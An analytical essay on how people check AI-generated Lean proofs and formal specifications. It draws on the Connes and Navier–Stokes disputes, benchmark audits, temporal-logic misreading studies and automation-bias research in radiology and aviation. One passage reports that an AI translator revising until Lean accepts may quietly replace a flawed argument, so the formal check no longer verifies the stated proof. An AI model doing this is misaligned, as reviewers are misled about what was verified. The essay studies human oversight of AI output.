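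The restriction is harmless for countable groups, the only kind this result needs. Suppose a countable group acts on an enormous Hilbert space and moves some unit vectors by arbitrarily little. A sequence of such vectors has only countably many images under the group, so the space those images span is small enough to have an exact copy in the group's own universe. If the group passes the Lean test, that copy contains a non-zero vector that the group does not move, and so does the enormous space.

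To approve this definition, the reader had to know the textbook version, notice a restriction that is easy to overlook in Lean code, and find an argument that the restriction was harmless. A library definition, such as Mathlib's zeta function, takes less work to check because other people have already compared it with the textbook version and proved theorems from it. A new local definition has usually been used only in the proof under review.

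The chance of misjudging at least one definition also grows with the number of definitions. If a reader judges each one correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, she gets all 22 right about 80% of the time and all 218 about 11% of the time.

OpenAI's metadata lists the review status of the whole development as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi read this as a record that no human expert checked the statements, though they concede that it does not prove nobody did. AI review of fidelity may have some value, but a case from the spring of 2026 is discouraging. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it had relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who then examined the output. One of them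 looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. His comment covers only one of the 26 books, so it is weak evidence about the average.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The disputed file states a counterexample to a conjecture Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. From any countable group, mathematicians can build an algebra of operators called the group von Neumann algebra. This construction usually loses information about the group, so very different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group whenever the group has property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). The ICC condition means that every element x except the identity has infinitely many distinct conjugates gxg⁻¹. OpenAI claimed that infinitely many different groups satisfy both conditions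 and share one algebra.

Within a day someone posted a critique, claiming to have traced the entire Lean development and found that OpenAI's groups are not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it publicly, and commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. Then people questioned where the critique had come from. The institution it named seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Someone audited its revision history, and some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, according to Kallel and El Louadi, there was still no public record of a qualified specialist reading the 223 lines and saying what they meant.

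Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics, but their description of the file largely answers the critique. They report that the formal statement explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups satisfy it. As they describe it, the dispute is about whether lemmas argued for one class of groups apply to the groups OpenAI actually used. Lean rejects any use of a lemma whose hypotheses are not met, so the written proof could contain that kind of mistake but the Lean proof could not. One of the other 21 definitions could still be faulty. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that an auditor cannot settle such a dispute by reading the statement alone. That seems too pessimistic, because a reader needed only the definition of ICC to settle this particular charge against the Lean proof.

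A separate counterexample has since made the dispute less important. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) constructs two different groups that meet both of Connes's conditions and have the same algebra. Zhou found the construction mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and had a draft by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's release. The proof is written in ordinary prose and includes a section on the ICC property. Zhou used Lean only to check selected parts. Zhou thanks three professors for comments and another colleague for a careful reading.

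Both constructions exploit the same weakness in the conjecture. Each group combines a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. A Fourier transform turns D into a space of points with a notion of volume. The algebra depends on how H moves those points but not on how the points add, so the group can change while the algebra stays the same. OpenAI changed D so that it contains elements of order four in one group and none in another. Zhou kept D and H the same and changed how H acts.

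Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that, as of September, the refutation of the conjecture no longer depended on OpenAI's proof alone. They add that nobody had independently reproduced the stronger claim of an infinite family. According to Zhou, specialists had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad. Neither construction disproves a narrower version about lattices in certain Lie groups.

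### An audit of the ten proofs, and an error in the audit

Sienicki and Sienicki's preprint summarises 18 reports on the ten results. No confirmed error in a principal result remains in those reports. The Connes chapter received only one report despite the public argument about it, and that report was favourable.

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, who wrote the summary of the reviews, acknowledge that the process had little independence. They organised the reviews, contributed to them and used generative AI in writing the summary. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw. Krzysztof Sienicki holds a chair at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which issued one of the project's two sets of reviewing guidelines. They warn readers not to assume that the 18 documents represent 18 independent reviewers or that people have reconstructed all ten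 proofs. Some reports examined how well the Lean statements match the manuscript, but the summary does not identify which definitions the reviewers compared.

Of the two reviewers of the eighth chapter, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, one wanted minor revisions, while the other wanted major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check fully. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as incompletely verified.

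The most instructive report alleged an error that did not exist. In an earlier audit of the sixth chapter, on a problem in quantum information, Sienicki and Sienicki objected to a lemma with this condition:

```
average over i of  P( not Wᵢ | W_D )  >  δ
```

The manuscript writes "not" as a bar over the W. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so a condition about failing looked like one about succeeding. The objection was correct for the altered formula, which had a counterexample. The human reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and the revised audit of 25 August records no confirmed defect. They had come close to rejecting a sound proof because they were reading the altered text instead of what OpenAI wrote.

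Later research supports some of the results without relying on the Lean files. OpenAI proved that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki report that a preprint by Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). This is a stronger theorem, so if Song is right and uses the same conventions, OpenAI's conclusion follows. It would follow even if one of the 40 local definitions in OpenAI's file were wrong, so Song's theorem is no evidence that those definitions are right. Two other papers build new examples using the method of OpenAI's third chapter, which requires understanding how the method works.

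Kallel and El Louadi want a named person to be responsible for reading statements. Under their proposal, journals that accept formalised results would record who compared each statement with the original question, and companies would list which definitions are local. They also ask companies to publish how many problems their models attempted. OpenAI reported an inference cost of under $2,000 per problem but not the number of failures, so outsiders cannot estimate how often its model produces a faulty result.

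### September: the Lean proof and the written proof differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth external force can drive a solution to a singularity, or "blow-up", in finite time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to produce the proof and another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. The written proof is 166 pages long. The "Navier–Stokes problem" usually refers to the equations without an external force, and OpenAI said it would not claim the Clay prize. Independent review was incomplete when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, and reviewers still had to check whether the Lean statement matches the announced theorem.

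In an October preprint, Bastounis and colleagues asked whether the Lean proof verifies the argument in the 166-page manuscript. OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalisations of the results in the manuscript, and a reader could easily take this to mean that Lean has checked the manuscript's argument.

They first show with a school-level example why it might not have. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. This is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it may well repair or replace a bad argument in the process.

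Their first example from the Navier–Stokes proof is a lemma about undoing a derivative. Given a smooth function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), the proof needs the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F, together with a bound on that function's derivatives. The two versions of the bound are:

```
manuscript:  first m derivatives of the answer  ≤  C × first (m + 4) derivatives of F
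Lean:        first m derivatives of the answer  ≤  K × first (m + 5) derivatives of F
```

The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it handles an infinite sum differently. Write F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, wave k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|^m, and undoing the directional derivative can multiply it by another |k|, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions such a sum converges for any power beyond 2, so the manuscript's version works, given its bound on the last factor. The Lean proof arranges the sum to use |k|^−4, which requires one more derivative of F. This makes its lemma slightly weaker, but F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the theorem still follows.

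In the second example, both proofs bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball to show that two solutions must coincide. The manuscript's bound uses only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also uses how fast that difference varies. The manuscript relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof takes a different route that needs only an easier fact about the same operator. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the manuscript's bound from the Lean one. The Lean proof would therefore not have revealed an error in the manuscript at this step.

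They gave both passages to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which described each mismatch after about three minutes. They named the passage and stated their concern in the prompts, so this does not show that the model could find such mismatches unaided. They describe their own manual comparison as delicate and highly time-consuming.

The mismatch between the manuscript and the Lean code is not evidence against the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. The code shows this only if its final statement matches the theorem OpenAI announced, which their two examples do not test. The mismatch matters most to people who want to use the manuscript's intermediate lemmas, because the kernel has checked different ones.

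Other researchers have started to take both the result and the criticism into account. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) cited OpenAI's preprint alongside the critique. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which appeared the same month, included both a written proof and a Lean proof of its theorem. According to its supplement, the formal proof "does not check these proof units" and follows the written one only at some steps. A similar statement in OpenAI's repository would have answered much of the criticism.

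### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook author who writes down an equation and defines N as the least whole number n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

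Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so neither N nor r exists, and a faithful translator would have refused to translate the remark. Lean accepts a translation anyway, because its library defines the least element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. The code then takes r to be 1 and proves that 4 = 4.

To know when to refuse, the translator must decide whether N exists for any equation an author might write down. No program can do this, even with an oracle for the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no program can solve either. The proof builds on the result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, that no general method can tell whether such equations have solutions. Bastounis and colleagues make the question harder without limit by using more complicated definitions of N, and they summarise this by saying that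 faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

That slogan overstates the theorem, which rules out only a translator that answers correctly for every possible text and never declines to answer. A translator could instead require a proof that N exists before accepting the definition, as mathematicians do, and decline to translate the text if the author gives none. It would reject some legitimate texts but would always avoid this problem. The theorem also doesn't explain the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because the Lean proof used a different argument within ordinary analysis.

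In practice, the number of readers limits how many statements can be checked. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Kallel and El Louadi allow one afternoon for the Connes file. At that rate, 300 statements would fill one reader's afternoons for more than a working year, and the reader would need to be a specialist in every field the statements came from.

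## Whether people can tell a right specification from a wrong one

More readers would help only if they can tell a correct formal statement from a faulty one. Roboticists have often assumed they can. Many write a robot's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, and recommend it on the grounds that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim. None reported an experiment in which anyone but its own authors interpreted the formulas, so Siu and colleagues ran one.

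### One rule, two paths

Their participants read formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which states when conditions on measured quantities, such as position, must hold. Two of its operators are G[a,b], which means that a condition holds at every time from a to b, and F[a,b], which means that it holds at some time from a to b.

Suppose a blue robot starts in column 0, row 0 of a grid and moves one square up, down or sideways at each step. A flag stands at column 2, row 0, and a red robot that never moves stands at column 1, row 1. Blue wins if it reaches the flag and gets back to column 0 by time 4 without entering red's square. Someone proposes this rule for blue, where x is the column and y the row:

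```
F[0,4](x = 2 and y = 0)  and  G[0,4](y ≤ 1)
```

In words, blue must be at the flag at some point and must never go above row 1. Both of these paths obey the rule:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | Blue wins |
| Path B | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,0) | Blue loses |

On path B, blue walks into red at time 2 and is still at the flag when time runs out. The rule is bad because it permits this, even though it also permits a win. Two more conditions would fix it: G[0,4] not (x = 1 and y = 1), which keeps blue off red's square, and G[4,4](x = 0), which puts blue at home at the end. Only path A then remains, because blue needs two steps to reach the flag and two to return.

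A rule can also be wrong because no path satisfies it. If the first condition were F[0,1], blue would have to cover two columns in one step, which is impossible.

### What 62 people made of such rules

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also wrote to formal-methods research groups to find experts. Participants read an explanation of the notation and practised on sample questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60, all for a capture-the-flag game like the one above. They earned 67 cents per correct answer, and the best scorer got a $25 bonus.

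For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: it is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because blue could satisfy it and still lose. "Valid" means that blue wins on every path the specification permits, so participants were judging whether the specification captured the goal of winning, not checking a derivation. To score on an invalid specification, a participant had to reject it for the right reason.

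On average, the participants got 13.6 of 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random choice among the three answers would score about 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so the average participant did worse than someone who answered "valid" every time, who would score about 50%.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Someone who rejected a dangerous specification because she thought no plan could satisfy it got no credit, even though her rejection would have stopped it in practice. The split between valid and invalid specifications is more informative and more worrying. Participants were right more often than wrong on the valid ones, but they were wrong more often than right, by an even wider margin, on those that let blue lose. Given the overall score of 45%, they must have classified fewer than about 40% of the invalid specifications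 correctly.

Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. In the example above, a reader who thinks only of path A finds nothing wrong with the rule. To reject the rule, she must also think of path B, and nothing in the formula points to that path.

The notation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants said they preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, although all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

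Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. It predicted correct answers in the statistical model, but its rank correlation with participants' scores was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and about equally confident when right and when wrong, so a colleague could not have used their confidence to decide which of their verdicts to trust. The evidence for education is weaker, because education was a significant factor in the same model but had no significant correlation with scores on its own.

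### Making people show their work

The Lincoln Laboratory team's suggestions included better training and example behaviours. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a form of both in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up that Siu also worked on. This time 55 adults judged ten specifications each, choosing only between valid and invalid.

A control group only judged whether each specification was valid. The other groups had to support each verdict with paths they drew themselves. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that every path obeyed the specification.

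| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up, so the exercise may have a modest benefit that the experiment could not detect. The exercise did take people much longer.

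Overall accuracy was 65%, but this isn't evidence that people had improved since the first experiment. With two possible answers instead of three, random guessing scores 50%, and even the control group reached 62%. Participants did about as well on invalid specifications as on valid ones, so the bias towards "valid" did not reappear. The earlier bias may have depended on the three-way choice or on the particular specifications in the first experiment.

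A reviewer who is 65% accurate on both sound and faulty specifications barely meets the definition of a meaningful audit. If 900 of 1,000 specifications were sound, she would approve 585 sound ones and 35 faulty ones, so 94.4% of her approvals would be sound, up from 90% without review. She would also reject 315 sound ones. Hurley and colleagues consider this level of accuracy unacceptable for most uses of automation.

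The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rightly rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. So some people rightly rejected a specification using a losing path that it ruled out, while others drew three winning paths that it allowed and missed the losing one. A specification is invalid if it allows even one losing path, so three winning paths cannot show that it is valid.

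One participant worked backwards by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Once the participant found that it could not get caught, he or she asked whether it could still miss the deadline. This is a good method for auditors because it directs the search at cases that would make approval a mistake. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such cases professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

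### Two ways to misread "until"

In both experiments, participants had to work out what a specification implied for every possible path. Comparing a formal statement with an English one is easier, since it mainly requires knowing what the formal statement means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this skill in linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes a sequence of states without measuring the time between them. They started the project after a roboticist introducing LTL in a research talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

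They first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, and kept the questions that exposed the most confusion. They then gave some of these questions to two later classes and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. All the formulas were short. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Putting a formula into English | Putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
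| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

"Until" caused much of the trouble in reading formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example `not(cookie) until homework-done` in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about a tutoring tool based on this research. In LTL, a child who never does the homework and never gets a cookie has broken this rule, because "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually. Most parents would say the child has kept it. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 got this wrong when they translated formulas into English, and so did two of the researchers.

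Other people made the opposite mistake and assumed a requirement that isn't there. They thought the first condition has to stop when the second begins, which would mean the child must eat a cookie the moment the homework is done.

Either misreading could lead a reviewer to approve the wrong formula. A parent who only wants to keep a child from eating cookies before finishing homework might accept the formula above, but a household robot built to satisfy it would also have to make sure the homework got done.

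Mistakes in writing matter to a reviewer too, since she may share the writer's misconception. One task was to write that a red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, experts among them, answered with a formula like this:

```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

The formula is true if the light is on at some point and stays off afterwards. A light that goes on, off, on again and then off forever still satisfies it, because the last flash meets the condition. The people who misread the formula had assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in research talks. A reviewer who shares it will think the formula is correct.

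In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also surveyed people who knew LTL about a variant for sequences that end, and again found errors among experts.

### Defects in published Lean statements

Some of the best evidence outside experiments comes from benchmarks, the collections of formal problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that search the problem statements for common errors and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all.

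The programs raised 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, such as a warning that a statement divides by something that might be zero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a careless division can change a statement's meaning without causing an error. In 398 cases the programs also produced a certificate that a machine can check, such as specific numbers for which the statement is false.

The 398 certified findings include some defects more than once, because several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of one another. Half of the findings, 199, come from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concern its use of axioms, which a prover can cite without proof. This is a serious flaw in a test, but it isn't a mistranslation of the mathematics. Many of the remaining defects make a statement false and therefore unprovable, so a reviewer who receives a finished proof will never see them.

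One ProverBench problem, about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, has several faults. With u standing for y − 2x, the English text gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The left side should be u + x√3, so the source was wrong before it was translated into Lean. The Lean version also leaves out the definition of u, which lets u be any whole number, and it has the equation hold for every n when it should hold for some n. The simplest solution, x = 0 and y = 1, exposes the original error. It makes u equal to 1, so under the English formula √3 would be a power of 2 + √3, which is false. The corrected formula gives 1, the zeroth power.

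Nobody knows how many people had read this problem closely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that AI systems translated most benchmarks into Lean, so the defects do not all reflect an expert's judgement. There is also no count of the errors that people found and fixed before release. The audit therefore shows that faulty statements survive publication and use by other researchers, but not how often reviewers approve them.

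### A theorem about nothing

A statement is vacuous if its conditions can never all hold. It is then true whatever it concludes, because there is no case where the conclusion could fail. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a vacuous statement about a repeating sequence W. The translator wanted N to be the shortest period of W, which is the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The Lean condition required that no N′ smaller than N be a period.

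The trouble is that N′ can be 0. Every sequence is unchanged by a shift of 0, so 0 always counts as a period, and no positive N can meet the condition. The following theorem uses the same condition to prove something absurd:

```lean
theorem nonsense (W : ℕ → Bool) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (h : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  (h 0 hN (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The last line applies the condition to a shift of 0, obtains a contradiction and concludes that 2 + 2 = 5. The proof contains no `sorry` and adds no axiom. Any reader would see from this conclusion that something had gone wrong, but in CombiBench the conclusion was a sensible claim about sequences, and the condition read much like a textbook definition of a shortest period. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 would have fixed the condition.

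The same problem arises with robots. If no path obeys a specification, then it is trivially true that every path obeying it wins. Siu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving such specifications a separate answer and counting them as invalid.

Software can catch some vacuous statements by trying to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone, as one of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers does. AI provers can also expose errors by accident. Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, solved problem 124 in a database of Erdős's problems, but in a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the misformalisation until Aristotle found a trivial proof, so a surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

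Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tried using language models to find errors of meaning. On 92 problems with known faults or corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would have had to check about four alarms to find one real error. Newer models may well do better.

### Would a specialist do better?

Volunteers in a grid game may tell us little about how well a number theorist can read a statement in number theory. Control participants in the second experiment spent about two minutes on each specification and had little at stake. A specialist can spend an afternoon on one, knows the standard definitions, and can check whether a new definition gives the right answer in cases she already understands. Earlier studies also suggest that experience helps. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Rick Vinter and others with computer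 scientists trained in Z, a notation for specifying software. Years of experience predicted correct readings better than anything else in those experiments, though even trained people sometimes fell back on the habits of everyday language.

But the objection is weaker than it looks, because the participants' errors did not come from a lack of domain knowledge. They knew the rules of the game and had a very clear intention, that blue should win, but they misjudged what the formula allowed. A number theorist who knows exactly what she wants to prove can make the same mistake, especially in a formal language she seldom uses. Hurley and colleagues agree that people who know the task domain would have been better subjects, but they expect more realistic intentions to be harder to check.

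Specialists do make such errors, as the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study did on one-line formulas. People with a background in logic also seem to want help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which put a driving-safety standard into STL, reports that a tool that displays example behaviours was useful for getting its own formulas right. Examples may help non-specialists as well, since people who cannot write a formula may still be able to judge a single execution, as *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) points out.

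The benchmark audit itself contains a mistake of this kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example of a faulty translation is a linear algebra textbook exercise. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V, the student must find a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional, and the audit wrongly says that the theorem needs it.

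The Lean statement is true, and more general than the exercise. Any U that meets the null space only in zero, and together with it spans V, satisfies the statement. Such a U exists in every vector space by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. People who were looking for errors in formal statements of undergraduate mathematics had reported a harmless fault.

None of these studies measured how often specialists approve a faulty formal statement in their own field, which is what a reader of OpenAI's results would most like to know. To find out, researchers would have to give specialists a mix of sound statements and statements with planted errors. They would also have to decide whether to tell the specialists that an AI system had already approved the statements, since that could introduce automation bias.

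## How people check automated output: radiology, aviation and AI explanations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

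### Wrong advice

The first ten suggestions were all correct. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they served to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
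| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, and the two sets of images were equally hard, the two columns would be about the same. The radiologists didn't simply copy the suggestions, since they departed from about one in five of the correct ones. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

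*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the system was simulated. The system was also wrong almost one time in three, which gave people good reason to stay alert. They might be less alert with a product that is rarely wrong.

Experience gave better protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they saw them without the markings, and 23% when they saw them with the markings. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. One possible reason is that an expert can see that the marked spot is a harmless variant, whereas a BI-RADS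 category is a matter of degree. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a label such as "agent-reviewed", which OpenAI attached to one of its August results. A mathematician who sees the label before reading the definitions is in much the same position as the radiologists. Unlike a radiologist, who has to decide from the images, she can also try a definition on cases she understands, but only if she thinks to do so.

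### When the aid is silent

Psychologists who study automation bias divide its errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone follows an automated aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in a simulated flight. Skitka describes this work in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

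Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

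| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the instruments. Aviation Today (2000) said the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. Students with the aid still did better overall, as the last row of the table shows. Whether that improvement outweighs the misses depends on how serious they are. A missed gauge affected only one event in a hundred for these students,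 but one wrong definition can make an entire formal proof irrelevant.

On average, students with the aid thought that it announced only 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid does not explain their errors. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. Telling reviewers that AI systems make mistakes may therefore do little to prevent such errors.

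Skitka tested other remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, though the partner also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, nor did telling students during training that they must verify. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

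Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, also relies on awareness. It names automation bias and requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. They would not normally cover approving a theorem. Skitka's results suggest that awareness helps somewhat when an aid gives wrong advice, but has no visible effect on what people miss when the aid gives no alert.

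Kallel and El Louadi propose naming the person who compared each formal statement with the original question. This approach relies on accountability instead. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" warning signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A reviewer's memory of what she checked may be unreliable in the same way, so it would be better to record the checks as she makes them.

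Radiologists make errors of omission too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers looked at mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On images where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also paused on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

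False alarms had the opposite effect from that in the aneurysm study. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they read the same cases without it. The tool shows a score out of 100 with each mark, and on one healthy mammogram the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that mammogram without the tool, but only two did so with it. The low score may have reassured them. This pilot study had only 60 cases, but it suggests that a tool can mislead professionals more by failing to mark an abnormality than by raising a false alarm.

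People reviewing a formal proof will often see no warnings from the tools, because the kernel and the other checks can all pass while a definition is wrong. The flight experiments did not test an aid like the kernel, which is almost perfectly reliable on validity (whether the proof is correct) but doesn't help the reviewer judge fidelity (whether the formalization matches what was intended). Reviewers might keep the two questions apart better than the students did, or the tools' excellent record on validity might make reviewers less careful about fidelity.

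### When faults are rare

If AI systems improve until nearly every formal statement they write is faithful, people will have to look for faults that they hardly ever find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this problem with visual search, in which people look at one image after another and report whether it contains a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase is called the low-prevalence effect.

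Cancer screening is a search of this kind. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that about three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so it is not limited to laboratory volunteers.

Suppose, using Wolfe's figures, that a reviewer reads 1,000 formal statements, half of them faulty, and misses 7% of the faulty ones. She lets 35 through. If the AI system improves until only ten in 1,000 are faulty, but her miss rate rises to 30%, she lets three through. The number of faulty statements she lets through has fallen by a factor of about 12, while the number she was given has fallen by a factor of 50. Her approval is also weaker evidence that a statement is sound. Even if she approves every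 sound statement, about 99.7% of the statements she approves are sound, compared with 99% before her review.

Experiments in which half of the material is faulty may overstate how many faults people catch in practice. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, half of the specifications were invalid, but the volunteers still tended to judge specifications valid.

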